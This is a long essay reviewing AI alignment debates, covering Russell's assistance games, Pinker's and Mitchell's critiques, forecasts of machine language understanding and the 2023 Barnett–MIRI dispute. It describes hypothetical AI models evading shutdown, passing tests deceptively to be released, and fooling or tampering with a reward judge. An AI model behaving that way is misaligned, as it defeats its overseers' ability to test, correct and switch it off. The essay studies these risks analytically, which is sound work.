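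Robbie gains from asking only while he is unsure what Harriet wants. If he already knows that the booking is worth +30, he gets +30 whether he asks or not, and if Harriet sometimes presses the switch by mistake, he does better not to ask. Russell accepted that the incentive to ask fades as the machine becomes more certain. This is the main objection in Arbital's article on deference, which argues that a clever machine will see that it could avoid being switched off, learn all it can from watching people and then act on its own conclusions. The article adds that if the machine's builders defined "human preferences" slightly wrongly, it will become very sure of the wrong answer. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), which describes the article as MIRI's reply to Russell's group, gives a comic example in which an AI built to satisfy our preferences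 announces that it will tile the universe with paperclips in our favourite colour, unsure only which colour that is.

Russell and MIRI agreed that a powerful machine could learn what people want by observing them, but they disagreed about whether builders knew how to make it look for that.

### Pinker, Mitchell and the stupid superintelligence

In *Enlightenment Now* (2018), the Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker mocked scenarios in which an AI causes disaster by taking its instructions too literally. In one, a machine told to maintain the water level behind a dam floods a town, "not caring about the people who drowned". Others involved paperclips, dopamine drips, people in jars and smiley faces. He thought such stories refuted themselves because they assume people brilliant enough to build an all-powerful AI but foolish enough to give it control of the universe without testing it, and an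 AI clever enough to rewire brains but stupid enough to cause havoc through elementary misunderstandings. He argued that working out what a speaker means in context is part of intelligence.

Pinker didn't invent these examples. The jars were in MIRI's own FAQ, which described the machine as having benevolent motives, so its readers could reasonably think the fear was about a well-meaning machine that blunders. But Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Alexander had each since published an explicit answer to the charge that such a machine would be stupid, and Pinker's refutation doesn't address those answers. It also doesn't fit his own first example, in which the problem is that the machine at the dam doesn't care.

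Russell replied in *Human Compatible* by pointing out that Pinker himself held that goals are separate from intelligence. Pinker had also written that intelligence is simply the ability to balance conflicting goals. Russell agreed that machines could do this, but said the danger came from human concerns that nobody had included among a machine's goals, because nothing in the standard model makes a machine take those concerns into account.

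Russell gave the same answer to the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who thought a program couldn't be smart enough to subvert human society without understanding the problems it was causing for people. Russell said the machine might well be aware of the problems, but they wouldn't count as problems by its objective. He conceded that both men had a point. Ignoring obvious signs of human distress seems stupid to us because we care about other people and know that we don't know everything they want. Russell wanted to build both traits into machines.

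That answers Pinker's point about misunderstanding but not his point about testing, which Soares had addressed in 2015. Soares wrote that if the builders overlook something when they train a machine, they will probably overlook it when they test it too. A machine that knows its operators are watching and would disapprove of its goals may also pass every test in order to be released. This second argument assumes that the machine understands its testers rather well, so it doesn't depend on the machine being stupid. Pinker's objection still has some force against the earlier stages of these stories, since engineers do test and correct weak machines, and the programmers in Yudkowsky's own example caught the heroin problem.

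Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at Portland State University and the Santa Fe Institute, replied to Russell in the *New York Times* in October 2019. Russell had asked in the same newspaper what would happen if a superintelligent climate system, told to restore carbon dioxide to its old level, decided to do so by getting rid of all the people. Mitchell compared this kind of fear to Isaac Asimov's stories about robots that misunderstand their laws. She thought Russell was imagining a machine with better social skills than any human but no common sense.

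On that point she was answering a popular version of the argument, even though she took her example from Russell. The climate system could have common sense, know that people would be horrified, and still be right that removing them would cut emissions. Russell's reply to Brooks also applies to her argument.

Her other argument is better and does bear on the texts. She wrote that human intelligence is closely integrated, and that emotions, desires and a sense of oneself can't easily be separated from the rest. If that is true of intelligence generally, engineers may never build a machine that combines an excellent understanding of people with a single crude goal that somebody typed in. Loosemore had similarly argued against separating goals from knowledge. Russell's reply to Brooks doesn't answer this argument, because he took the separation for granted as part of the standard model. Bostrom's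 orthogonality thesis doesn't settle it either, because it is only about what is possible. Human beings are some evidence against her argument, since a skilled con artist has an integrated mind and understands the victim very well.

Mitchell's book *Artificial Intelligence: A Guide for Thinking Humans* came out the same month. In it she argued that the AI systems of 2019 didn't understand the images and sentences they processed, and that people might trust them with too much anyway. She quoted the computer scientist Pedro Domingos, who said that people worry about computers getting too smart and taking over the world, but the real problem is that they are too stupid and have already taken it over.

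## When did these writers expect machines to understand ordinary language?

Mitchell argued that the machines of 2019 didn't understand the sentences they processed. Writers on AI risk mostly described future machines, and they seldom said in what order those machines would gain their abilities. The order matters because if machines understood people only once they were superintelligent, that understanding would come too late to help the builders choose a goal. A weaker machine that understood people could answer questions about what they want, criticise a draft of the goal, or supply the concept that the goal refers to.

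How long builders have to use a machine's understanding of people also depends on how fast its ability grows. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a machine begins to understand people when its ability reaches 100 and can resist its builders when it reaches 120. If it gains 10 points a year, the builders have two years. If its ability doubles every day, they have about six hours. A writer who expects very fast growth can therefore doubt that understanding will come early enough to be useful, without thinking that language is especially hard for machines.

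### "Only modestly harder"

The most quoted evidence on timing comes from the discussion of a 2010 LessWrong post, *Existential Risk and Public Relations*. In it, a graduate student in mathematics, posting as multifoliaterose, complained that Yudkowsky's grand claims about his own importance were putting off people who might otherwise worry about human extinction. The post led to a long argument about the credibility of the Singularity Institute, as MIRI was then called.

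One reader of *Existential Risk and Public Relations* agreed with its point about publicity but had a deeper objection, that nobody can reliably predict which new technologies people will develop. Someone replied by citing IBM's Watson, which could beat people at *Jeopardy!*. The reader could imagine a machine that might one day understand an English sentence, but thought a superintelligence in control of the Earth's destiny was on a completely different scale.

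Another commenter replied that taking charge of the planet's future was "only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English", just as Einstein was only a little cleverer than George W. Bush. Yudkowsky answered "Well said" and said he would try to remember the tagline.

Yudkowsky didn't write the sentence, though people sometimes discuss it as if he had. Its author refers to him as "EY" and mentions that he makes a similar point. Yudkowsky endorsed the sentence warmly, and it is fair to treat it as something he believed in 2010.

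It is less clear what he was endorsing. The remark could be about the speed of progress, meaning that a superintelligence will follow soon after a machine that understands English, or about alignment, meaning that the danger comes from machines that don't understand us until it's too late. The rest of the comment supports the reading about speed. The commenter compared the doubter to someone sixty years earlier who could imagine a computer playing a legal game of chess but not one beating several grandmasters at once. That step took a few decades, and the commenter doubted that the step from understanding English to controlling the Earth would take as long. Nobody in the exchange was discussing how to choose a machine's goal.

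The remark still matters for alignment, because a short gap leaves little time to get help from a machine that understands English. But "less than a few decades" could mean ten years, which is a long time to be able to ask such machines for advice.

A critic in the same thread pointed out that people could once have said, wrongly, that controlling the Earth was only modestly harder than playing good chess. A defender replied that understanding language requires a much deeper model than playing chess does, and compared a machine that understands language to a program that could learn any board game to an expert standard without anyone coding in the rules. On this view, a machine that understands a sentence already has something like general intelligence. That makes the tagline easier to believe, but no longer very informative about a program that handles ordinary requests well and is still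 bad at other things.

### What Yudkowsky expected in 2013

A better source is Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy*, the transcript of a 2013 meeting. At the meeting, Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser defended MIRI's plans to Karnofsky, machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt, and Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic.

Steinhardt thought that companies would work on teaching machines what people want, because they would need machines to pursue goals that are difficult to write by hand. His example was software that watches an expert drive and infers that the driver likes smooth, dry road and avoids slippery road. Yudkowsky asked whether the programmers had sorted the road into types beforehand, which they had, and said he would be very impressed by a machine that came up with the concept of slipperiness by itself.

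Yudkowsky could believe that, before the end of the world, a program would notice someone changing "Fred" to "George" in variable names and offer to make the remaining changes. He expected much less on more abstract tasks, and doubted that an AI that had never heard of video games could watch someone play *Super Mario Bros.* and work out that the player was trying to survive. In general, he predicted that "commercial-grade AIs stay well below human levels of abstraction".

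Yudkowsky's clearest claim about timing in the years before language models was that commercial AI might have no smooth path to superintelligence because of *foom*, a nickname for an AI improving itself explosively. He expected foom to bring a sudden jump in how sophisticated a machine's concepts could be. He had defended such a jump in a long 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, who expected more gradual progress. Anyone who expects this jump will expect machines to have crude concepts before it and excellent ones after it, with very little in between.

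Yudkowsky did not present his forecast as a certainty, and it was more about inferring people's goals than about reading English. It was still wrong, because a chatbot that writes the letter you had in mind is working with concepts much closer to human ones than he expected from a commercial product.

He also said that if he did think there was a gradual commercial path to extrapolated volition, the scheme he had proposed in 2004, he would set that problem aside and expect commercial AI to produce the understanding it needed. He added that he had more or less set it aside already because it was too difficult to work on. His view of timing therefore affected what he thought MIRI needed to do.

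Later in the meeting, Steinhardt described a system that understands English well enough to turn a question into a precise logical form, looks up the answer in a large database and reports it. He suggested that Amodei thought people could plausibly build this, while Yudkowsky thought that understanding English as people do would require further reasoning that gave the system goals. Yudkowsky wasn't sure he had followed, but said that people might be able to build an oracle with no goals, though it would take "an additional 50 years" beyond the time needed for Friendly AI.

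Yudkowsky's number was part of a point about how powerful AI would be built, not a forecast about language. He expected people and AIs to build it together, and an AI without goals would have no design goals and so couldn't help, leaving the programmers to do all the work. Amodei and Steinhardt replied that programmers already get help from compilers and proof assistants, which are not agents in any interesting sense. If Steinhardt had described Yudkowsky's view correctly, though, it leaves no stage at which a machine understands English but doesn't yet have goals. Karnofsky hoped for something like that stage. He told the meeting that Friendly AI was so hard that people shouldn't attempt it until they had a capable tool to help them, and that the right laboratory was one where "you're able to poke your AI".

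At the meeting, Yudkowsky described his usual AI, which pleases people until it finds an easier way to get smiles. Amodei objected that its model of the world must be very brittle. In his best-known line from the meeting, Yudkowsky answered that the AI "totally understood the difference" between happiness and a smiley face. He didn't say whether it had understood this while the programmers were still testing it, when its understanding could have been useful to them.

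### Tegmark's short window

The physicist Max Tegmark, who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, explicitly described the timing problem for general readers. In *Friendly AI*, an excerpt from *Life 3.0*, Tegmark (2017) wrote that an AI must learn our goals, adopt them and retain them.

Learning what people want is difficult because they leave so much unsaid. A self-driving car told to take you to the airport as fast as possible would, if it obeyed literally, get you there covered in vomit and chased by helicopters. Tegmark thought a machine could learn these unstated preferences by watching people, but one observation can have several explanations. A machine that sees a firefighter run into a burning building and save a baby might conclude that she values the baby's life, that she was cold, or that she wanted exercise. It would need to see many people in many situations, perhaps in films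 and books as well as in real life.

A machine that has learned our goals may still not adopt them. On this point, Tegmark took up the value-loading dilemma that Bostrom had posed in 2014. He described the time for loading goals as the brief period between when the machine is "too dumb to get you and too smart to let you". Children spend years in the equivalent period, but he thought an AI might pass through it in days or hours.

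Tegmark was more definite than Bostrom about when understanding arrives, writing that a machine needs human-level intelligence to understand human goals fully. But he thought machines that could infer goals would be useful long before superintelligence, and imagined a robot that works out what a retired man values so that he needn't explain everything. These claims are consistent if partial understanding comes early and full understanding comes late. A car, for example, needs only partial understanding to get you to the airport without making you sick. Tegmark's window concerns full understanding of human goals, so we can't infer from it when a machine would follow an ordinary request.

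Tegmark also described a way to escape the deadline. If people could build a corrigible AI, one that doesn't mind being switched off and altered, they could let it become superintelligent, turn it off, install their goals, and repeat this whenever they disliked the results. Then it wouldn't matter that the machine had come to understand people late. But they would have to make the AI corrigible while it was still primitive, and he said only that some researchers hoped this was possible.

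Retaining a goal, which he considered the hardest part, raises a different problem about timing. A machine may understand its goal well enough at the start, then learn more and discover that the goal makes no sense. In his example, programmers build a friendly AI to maximise the number of people whose souls go to heaven. It promotes compassion and church attendance until it understands human consciousness completely and finds that there are no souls.

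### Gallabytes and Bensinger

In the 2023 discussion under Barnett's post on MIRI and the specification of human values, a commenter called gallabytes wrote that Yudkowsky had "very clearly thought" a major part of the problem was that AIs wouldn't understand human concepts and preferences until after they became superintelligent, or very slightly before. Gallabytes added that things hadn't gone that way.

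In a remark that Barnett quoted, Bensinger had already conceded that he and Yudkowsky "didn't predict" that AI would reach the language ability of GPT-3 or GPT-4 so early, for instance before it could match humans in general science. He called this an update to some of their models of AI. Failing to predict that this ability would come early is different from predicting that it would come late, but Yudkowsky's forecast about commercial AI in 2013 comes close to the second.

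Bensinger denied that the date when machines would understand ordinary language had ever been a major part of the problem. As a test, he imagined going back to 2008 and telling Yudkowsky that people would solve much of language processing years before superintelligence. If gallabytes were right, Yudkowsky would have answered that this was wonderful news and solved a major part of the problem. Bensinger was pretty sure that he wouldn't have.

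When a reader asked where Yudkowsky had "very clearly" said any of this, another participant offered the 2010 tagline as "some support". Bensinger was baffled, and said that expecting less progress on language was at most a falsified prediction and didn't show that Yudkowsky considered language a major part of alignment. Another commenter, Chris van Merwijk, wouldn't call the prediction falsified, because the 2010 comment allowed up to a few decades between understanding English and controlling the Earth. The tagline is indeed weak evidence for gallabytes's charge, since it doesn't address what makes alignment hard.

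The participant who had quoted it replied that Yudkowsky might have told stories such as the one about the mother in the burning building because he expected machines to understand language late. Barnett had similarly guessed in a footnote that MIRI thought objectives were hard to specify partly because it expected language understanding to arrive just before human-level AI, too late to help. Pressman later drew much the same inference about Bostrom. The guess is plausible, and it fits what Bensinger had argued about seed AIs in his own essay on the genie. But it is still an inference, and none of the people it describes had explicitly given it as their reason.

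The 2013 transcript is better evidence for Bensinger's test than the tagline, although it is five years too late for his imaginary trip. Yudkowsky said there that he would have handed part of the work to commercial AI if he had expected it to get that far, so early understanding would have been welcome news. But he estimated that this part, getting the *meta-utility function* right, was about 10% of the work. The meta-utility function is the rule by which a machine works out what its goal should be. The other 90% was building the rest of the AI so that the rule kept working while the machine improved itself. On those figures, gallabytes was right about when Yudkowsky expected understanding but misjudged how much of the problem depended on it.

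Gallabytes has one good reply in the transcript, and it concerns transparency. Yudkowsky said that if Friendly AI turned out much easier than he expected, it would be because "it's easier to do transparency than I think", meaning that people could see what the machine was thinking. He worried that the machine's concepts would be so foreign that one of its millions of daily goals might take five pages to explain in English. When Bensinger asked gallabytes for concrete ways good language ability would help if superintelligence were eight years away, gallabytes suggested making text a bottleneck, so that systems have to "think out loud" in words people can read.

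Bensinger asked whether this idea, together with four other easy ones, would solve a major part of the problem. He accepted that language ability made new research possible and said MIRI had taken an interest in it, but he distinguished a direction that might help a little from a breakthrough. Yudkowsky gave gallabytes a similar answer. He called language models a small reason for hope, since human sentences might come to play an essential part in a machine's thinking, and deep learning a huge reason for pessimism because it is so opaque.

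MIRI's texts from before GPT-3 contain very little about ordinary language by itself, as opposed to human values or general intelligence. Soares and Fallenstein's research agenda and Arbital's ranking of designs both mention it briefly but give no date. Both allow for fluent machines that are far from superintelligent, but neither includes plans for a period of years in which such machines exist.

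## Did the authors reinterpret their older texts after language models arrived?

After OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, people soon began asking whether Yudkowsky, Soares and Bensinger should now think alignment was easier than they had said. Barnett put the question most carefully, in a post that October, but the discussion still became a long quarrel in which the two sides mostly argued about different claims. He later added a warning at the top that he was not saying MIRI had thought AIs wouldn't understand human values, and that this was the last thing he wanted readers to take from the post.

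### What Barnett claimed

Barnett began with a summary of the debate that he admitted was a caricature. In it, critics said that Yudkowsky's genie stories had made common sense look very hard for machines, and that it had turned out to be fairly easy. People at MIRI replied that the hard part had always been getting an AI to care. Barnett agreed that they had never thought the problem was only one of understanding, and that they had generally described caring as an extra difficulty.

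His complaint was instead about what he called value identification or value specification, the problem of programming a computer with an explicit function that rates outcomes roughly as ordinary people would. A machine that merely understands human values may lie about them or stay silent. An explicit function returns a value for an outcome you put in, and in principle you can connect it to a program that maximises whatever function it receives.

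Barnett thought MIRI had considered it hard both to get a function that judges outcomes about as well as an average person and to get an AI to maximise that function. He thought GPT-4 had made the first problem look much easier, because it gave sensible answers to moral questions, usually did what people intended instead of what they literally asked, and did so in text that anyone could read. He expected that people would soon be able to ask such a model whether an outcome was good and use its answers as an adequate human value function, and he offered to bet on it. He did not claim that GPT-4 cared about human values or that the second problem had become easy.

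Much of his evidence came from texts discussed above, including MIRI's research agenda and the talks of 2016 and 2017. He also cited a post in which Yudkowsky listed five theses about AI, including that human value is complex, and concluded that Friendliness would carry a "large bounded extra difficulty".

Barnett expected MIRI to answer that a safe goal needs much better judgement than an average person's. He thought this would be inconsistent with *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, where the wish has to contain all the judgements "you would make" and "you" are an ordinary person whose mother is in a burning building. Yudkowsky had also written in 2022 that by alignment he meant only getting an AI that probably wouldn't kill literally everyone, not one that matches exact human values.

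A fair test for both sides is whether anyone wrote down their reading before 2020. Half of Barnett's reading, that value specification was considered hard, passes easily. Soares and Fallenstein had called it "implausible if not impossible" to write out the operators' intentions for a machine, and Arbital said in 2017 that every formal proposal for a function that could find human values had failed. The other half is that a program that answered questions as well as an average person would have counted as a solution, or most of one. Lauro Langosco, who took part in the discussion, said he had never seen MIRI claim that such a program would be hard to build, including in the texts Barnett cited. Barnett replied that MIRI didn't need to have made that exact claim, because it had said that value specification was hard.

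The definition of the value identification problem was part of the trouble. Barnett took it from Arbital's entry on the problem because he couldn't find a clear one elsewhere. Bensinger pointed out that the entry was three sentences long and didn't specify whether the valuable outcomes had to be pinpointed in the machine's beliefs or in its goals.

### Predicting and wanting

Yudkowsky replied that since 1996 he had never thought a superintelligence would have trouble predicting something as simple as what a human would give a thumbs-up. He added that anyone who concluded from a close reading that he had thought so in 2008 or 2018 had reached a contradiction and should start again.

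This relies on his memory rather than the texts, but on superintelligence the texts support him. He wished someone had archived the old conversations in one place, so that he could point to the many passages where he had separated prediction from preference. His 2008 reply to Legg is one of them.

He also said that critics had misread the role of complexity in the wishes essay. He had meant that getting anything at all into an AI's preferences is hard, and that the complexity of human wishes makes it harder and more dangerous because there is so much to get in. Critics, he said, thought the essay went straight from "wishes are complex" to "an AI will find it hard to produce the right wish". In his view, putting human wishes into the AI's predictive model doesn't solve the problem of getting them into its preferences. He compared it to making smoother ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine.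 The machine might need good bearings, but better ones shouldn't make anybody more hopeful about building it.

Yudkowsky then overstated his case by writing that MIRI "is always in every instance" talking about getting something into the AI's preferences. In *Magical Categories* he had called the real problem of Friendly AI "one of communication" and had described an AI that learns the wrong boundary for "smile" from its examples. One of his defenders read that passage as being about whether people can still shape an AI's goals by the time it has a nearly complete idea of what they mean by "goodness". This is a sensible reading, but it makes the passage a Timing claim as well. The defender also thought that Yudkowsky, like most people, had been surprised by how well the AIs of 2022 picked up complicated concepts.

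Yudkowsky admitted something similar. He wrote that he hadn't expected GPT-4, because the path of a technology is harder to predict than where it ends up, so he and his colleagues hadn't phrased their explanations in a way that would be hard to misread once it existed. This plausibly explains how an author can hold one view throughout and still write texts that seem to express another. He also concedes here that the texts were easy to misread.

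Some readers doubted that predicting and wanting were clearly distinct in a system like GPT-4. One asked how anyone knew that the model only predicted human preferences and didn't share them, and what evidence about its inner workings could support such a confident claim. Another, Max H, answered that a language model by itself only gives probabilities for the next piece of text, and that programmers decide what to do with them. Vojta Kovarik strongly agreed with MIRI that the problem was never about predicting preferences, but he thought that current models do care about human preferences. In his view the aim had always been to get powerful AIs to care *robustly*, so that they would generalise correctly and keep caring under much stronger optimisation. That is a more demanding Caring claim than the one in most of the old stories, where the machine pursues smiles from the start.

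### The claim he had not made

Barnett answered Yudkowsky by quoting a passage from his own post that explicitly rejected the view Yudkowsky was refuting. He guessed that Yudkowsky was replying to a "stock character" representing everyone who had made the cruder argument to him before. Soares and Bensinger then replied to Barnett much as Yudkowsky had. Barnett added a note to his post saying that all three had misinterpreted it, that readers had upvoted their replies anyway, and that this made him pessimistic about having a nuanced conversation on LessWrong.

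Barnett was mostly right about this, but his post was easy to misread. A reader, TekhneMakre, thought that Yudkowsky had missed the distinction between a machine that contains human values somewhere and one that makes them available as an explicit function. TekhneMakre had missed it too at first, because much of the post sounded as if Barnett didn't understand Yudkowsky's point. Barnett admitted that he had added the clearest paragraph on the distinction later, though the version that the three men answered already said that GPT-4 makes its judgements visible, "rather than merely passively knowing right from wrong". A year later he blamed his own careless language for a misreading he could have predicted.

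TekhneMakre also wrote a summary that Barnett accepted as reasonably accurate. In it, Yudkowsky says that human values are complex, so they make a very small target that nobody will hit by chance. Barnett answers that a program can now reach them with a very short instruction to call GPT and ask it what's good.

Another commenter argued that a short instruction isn't enough, because what matters is how simple the right goal is *compared with the wrong ones*, given everything the machine already knows. Suppose training tends to produce the simplest goal that fits the data, and each extra bit of description makes a goal half as likely. To use invented numbers, a poorly informed machine might need 1,020 bits to describe human values and 1,000 to describe another goal that leads to the same behaviour in training. A well-informed machine might need only 40 and 20. Human values have become far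 easier to describe, but so has the rival goal, so the odds against human values are still 2^20 to one, or about a million to one.

The gap may change. The commenter thought language models had taught us something about its size, because predicting text might be easier to describe as a goal than human values. The argument also assumes that training favours simple goals in this way. But it addresses the claim Barnett made, which much of the discussion didn't.

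### What Soares's paper meant

Soares said he felt Barnett had misunderstood his past arguments. As evidence he quoted the abstract of his paper on value learning, which warns that a machine intelligent enough to understand its designers' intentions "would not necessarily act as intended". He took this as support for his recollection that he had never used "value learning" to mean getting an AI to understand human values, and as a sign that he wasn't rewriting the past.

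The sentence comes from the abstract of the version that Barnett cited, which he dated to 2016. Soares didn't include it in his abstract for the earlier version, where he warned that the fit between human intentions and a formal specification could be poor, a point much closer to Barnett's subject. The Caring claim was in the body of the paper from the start, so Soares remembered his view correctly. But the quotation doesn't rebut Barnett, who had himself said the same thing about caring.

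Bensinger made a better case from the paper. Barnett had quoted its statement that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human "would be no easy task", and had replied that GPT-4 was already pretty good at it. Bensinger explained that Soares was describing a procedure in which programmers would look inside the AI, find the part that models a person, find that person's preferences within it, and connect them to the AI's own goals.

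The paper's discussion of diamonds shows why this could be difficult even if the AI knows a great deal. Programmers want an AI to make diamond, so they write a tool that finds carbon atoms in the AI's model of the world. Then the AI learns nuclear physics, and its model now contains protons, neutrons and electrons instead of atoms. The tool no longer finds any carbon, so the AI has no preference between almost any two futures, and it acts on the tiny remaining chance that its universe has fundamental carbon atoms hidden somewhere.

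Soares had therefore published, well before 2020, a version of the specification problem that a machine's good understanding of people doesn't solve. Barnett could answer that people don't need to find anything inside GPT-4, because they can ask it questions in English. How much this helps depends on what the answers are used for.

Soares guessed that Barnett took him to have once believed that getting an AI to answer questions like "Alice is in labour and your car has a flat tyre, what do you do?" would take enormous work. He objected that the hard part of specifying values had always been "singling out concepts that are robustly worth optimizing for", not working out that you should call an ambulance.

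Barnett said the guess was close to his meaning, but answered the objection by claiming that GPT-4 could single out such concepts nearly as well as ordinary people. Soares didn't disagree, because he thought ordinary people couldn't do it either, at least not directly and not in a form that anyone could connect to a superintelligent optimiser. He did think careful people could do it indirectly, by specifying a procedure for finding out what is good instead of describing the good. Yudkowsky's extrapolated volition is such a procedure.

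Barnett asked for a prediction, and Soares said he didn't expect the next generation of models, if trained only on data up to 1990, to come up with an idea like extrapolated volition when asked what superintelligent machines should do. But he admitted that this prediction was only loosely connected to the ability they were arguing about.

In the same exchange, Soares explained that when he wanted to show people that choosing a goal was a problem at all, he usually began with how fragile human values are, because most audiences needed that step first. He then introduced indirection, and after that he advised giving a first powerful AI some minimal task instead. He now said that value learning wasn't all that hard if you could assume that indirection worked, though getting it right would be difficult. A reader who saw only the first step would have come away with Barnett's impression.

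### Does reality correct goals?

One reader asked Yudkowsky why getting human values into an AI's preferences should be so much harder than getting them into its beliefs. If a model can identify human values when asked, their complexity can't be what makes them hard to get into its preferences.

Bensinger answered that reality "bites back" when an AI has false beliefs but not when it has the wrong preferences. An AI that reasons badly about human psychology will probably reason badly about astrophysics and economics, so almost any test will reveal the defect. But an AI that doesn't value human welfare can be just as good at astrophysics as one that does. He added that people teach an AI about the economy by giving it good habits of reasoning and some basic knowledge, and it works out the rest. He saw no such shortcut for making it *value* a particular state of the economy, so the more complicated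 the goal, the more people have to put in themselves.

This argument passes the test, because Soares had published much the same asymmetry with his 2017 talk.

A commenter called 1a3orn objected that developers decide which errors training penalises. If half of an AI's training examples reward it for doing the right thing, then learning the wrong preferences is penalised as heavily as learning false facts. Bensinger agreed that training exerts some pressure of this kind but thought it had limits, which he illustrated with the goal of maximising diamond. An AI that really wants to calculate digits of pi might work out that making diamonds will help it do so, perhaps because its programmers want them. It will then behave exactly like an AI that wants diamonds, so training can't favour one over the other. He also argued that an AI with half of the right goal comes under no extra pressure to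 acquire the rest, and that nobody can use training to correct an AI after it has destroyed the world.

1a3orn was unconvinced, especially by the second point. 1a3orn argued that an AI that has learned not to lie, but not that lying to Nazis is acceptable, will be rated poorly the next time the subject comes up. On this view, feedback becomes more detailed as the mistakes get smaller, just as a simulated robot learns to stumble forward before it learns to walk cleanly.

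On the evidence they discussed, 1a3orn has the stronger argument about half-learned goals, since training data can cover the second half as well as the first. Bensinger's example of pi is harder to answer because it assumes the AI already behaves perfectly. But it only works if the AI understands its training well enough to play along, and it doesn't show how often training would produce such an AI.

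### Phone a friend

Several people thought that GPT-4 couldn't be the advance Barnett described, because human judgment was already available and just as good. Bensinger asked what problem is solved by having an AI system consult another AI when it could consult a human. A comment under TekhneMakre's summary argued that "Dial a random phone number and ask the person who answers what's good" is also a very short instruction, but nobody thinks it solves any of the alignment problem. It added that phoning a moral philosopher wouldn't help either.

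The replies focused on how a person differs from a program. One commenter said a person on the phone won't know the background to the AI's decision, can't absorb all of it, and thinks more slowly than the AI, whereas a language model within the system could share the AI's knowledge and train of thought. Another said a model could train an AI for far longer than any person. These are real advantages, since a developer needs millions of judgements to train an AI this way. Barnett said he saw considerably more value in having the function in a computer, but that his main point was historical, because MIRI had described such a function as both important and hard to get.

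If anyone could always have obtained an adequate human value function by phoning a neighbour, then MIRI's writers must have spent so long on a different problem. They were looking for a function that a very powerful optimiser could maximise safely.

Some more invented numbers show why this is a higher standard. Suppose a judge, human or machine, rates plans correctly except for one in 10,000, a terrible plan that it gives a wonderful score. Someone who asks about five plans has a 99.95% chance of seeing no mistakes. An optimiser that searches a million plans will find about a hundred terrible plans with wonderful scores, and because it picks the highest-scoring plan, it will choose one of them. The same judge is therefore much more dangerous to rely on when an optimiser is choosing the plan.

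Barnett accepted this for superintelligence. He wrote that a human-level specification might have "weird bugs" when something optimises it to the extreme, and that people would still need better ways to supervise machines more capable than they are. But he thought millions of human-level AIs with the right values would help a lot with that. When Daniel Kokotajlo asked what he was proposing, Barnett agreed that it was roughly to have a future model judge outcomes as good or bad, and to use these judgements as rewards when training a more capable agent. He gave the general strategy a better than even chance of working to his satisfaction.

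That still leaves open what the agent would learn to want. Kokotajlo's possibilities included outcomes that the judge rates as good, outcomes that the judge would rate as good if nobody had tampered with it, and outcomes that really are good for people. An agent that wanted the second kind wouldn't tamper with the judge, but if it came across harmful text that happened to fool the judge, it would have every reason to produce that text. This is the same problem as in Yudkowsky's smile example, although the judge is a much better measure than smiles.

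The participants also disagreed about how good the judge needed to be. One MIRI sympathiser thought this explained the whole disagreement, because writings such as *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* had always set a standard well above ordinary human judgement. Bensinger disagreed, saying he would be satisfied with an AI that built some useful technology under human control and then shut itself down, which requires no new moral philosophy. Barnett has good historical evidence that the problem, as described around 2015, included some fairly modest goals. Yudkowsky had advised people to build limited "task" AIs before attempting anything like extrapolated volition, and Arbital treated getting even these AIs' goals from training data as a difficulty.

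### The note of May 2024

Seven months after Barnett's post, Yudkowsky added his own correction in a note at the top of *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*. He denied that he had expected superintelligences to have trouble understanding people. He also pointed out that the essay's example isn't literally about an AI, and said he would have used one if he had been writing about what AIs can't do. He wrote that the essay's point about complexity mattered as part of a larger argument about what people would need to get a superintelligence to want.

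The first part of the note is right about the Outcome Pump, which has no mind. The larger argument is harder to find in the essay, which never compares what a machine predicts with what it wants. But the note's reading of the essay was in print about nine years before GPT-3. As Bensinger noted, the 2011 paper on complex value systems reuses the burning building example and explicitly locates the problem in the agent's utility function.

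The note rejects the idea that a superintelligence would fail to understand people, but Barnett had rejected that idea too. It doesn't address his charge that the essay made it look nearly impossible to give a machine an adequate statement of what people want. A reader could fairly draw that conclusion from the essay's remark that there is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality.

The reviewer who complained that Yudkowsky offered only a denial also did not accept his word on what the essay means. Someone who read Yudkowsky's essays in 2024, the reviewer argued, has a better idea of what they say than someone who read them in 2008, and this applies to Yudkowsky's own memory too. The reviewer called the essay "a glorious parable about AI and genies", thought it implausible to deny this, and cited the death of the author, the literary theory that writers have no special authority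 over what their texts mean. The reviewer added that defences like Yudkowsky's imply that he was a bad writer who attracted bad readers, since so many apparently literate people would have to have misread him, both then and now.

The reviewer is right that Yudkowsky's memory of what he meant doesn't outweigh the text of "The Hidden Complexity of Wishes." But in his note, Yudkowsky doesn't deny that the essay is a parable about AI. He says only that the example isn't *literally* about an AI, and then applies the lesson to superintelligence. The text also supports his account, since the Outcome Pump takes no instructions in English and the safe genie is the one that shares your values.

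### Did they invent, inflate or drop anything?

People who accuse the authors of revising history usually run together three charges that need different evidence.

The first accusation, that they invented the Caring claim after chatbots turned out to understand people, is false. The claim appears in Yudkowsky's dialogues of 2001, Bensinger's essay of 2013, Bostrom's book of 2014 and MIRI's papers, and Alexander explained it to the general public in 2016. Barnett never made this accusation.

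A weaker version of the claim that older texts were reinterpreted deserves more attention, because the phrase "doesn't care" has changed somewhat in meaning. Barnett noticed, and Bensinger agreed, that Bensinger's genie cares intensely about the goal its programmers wrote and is indifferent only to what they meant by it. In more recent arguments, the AI may not pursue the goal its builders chose, even if they chose well. Researchers call this problem *inner alignment*, while *outer alignment* concerns whether the chosen goal matches what the builders intend. The newer meaning also predates 2020, at least in outline, since Soares used evolution in 2017 to argue that training for one thing can produce a mind that wants something else. But it was less prominent in the older writing, and people who quote "the genie knows, but doesn't care" today often have the newer meaning in mind.

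The second charge, that the Caring claim grew in importance, is partly true. In the 2016 talk, Yudkowsky asked why anyone should expect alignment to be hard, and answered with a story about programmers who give an AI the wrong utility function. In 2017 Soares described the critical work as both designing a good way for the machine to learn values and making sure that its search for actions was properly connected to those values. By 2023 he was writing that the "lion's share" of the problem was pointing powerful thinking at anything at all, and Barnett summarised MIRI's position as treating this as about 99% of the problem.

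Soares said that he had believed this for a long time, and some evidence from before 2020 supports him. At the 2013 meeting with Karnofsky, Yudkowsky estimated that the rule for finding the right goal was about 10% of the work. Bensinger recalled that in 2014 MIRI had used "value specification" for whatever would remain once people could reliably build an AI that maximised diamonds, and had considered it a "smallish but nontrivial" part of the work. His recollection dates from 2023, but it fits the 2013 estimate.

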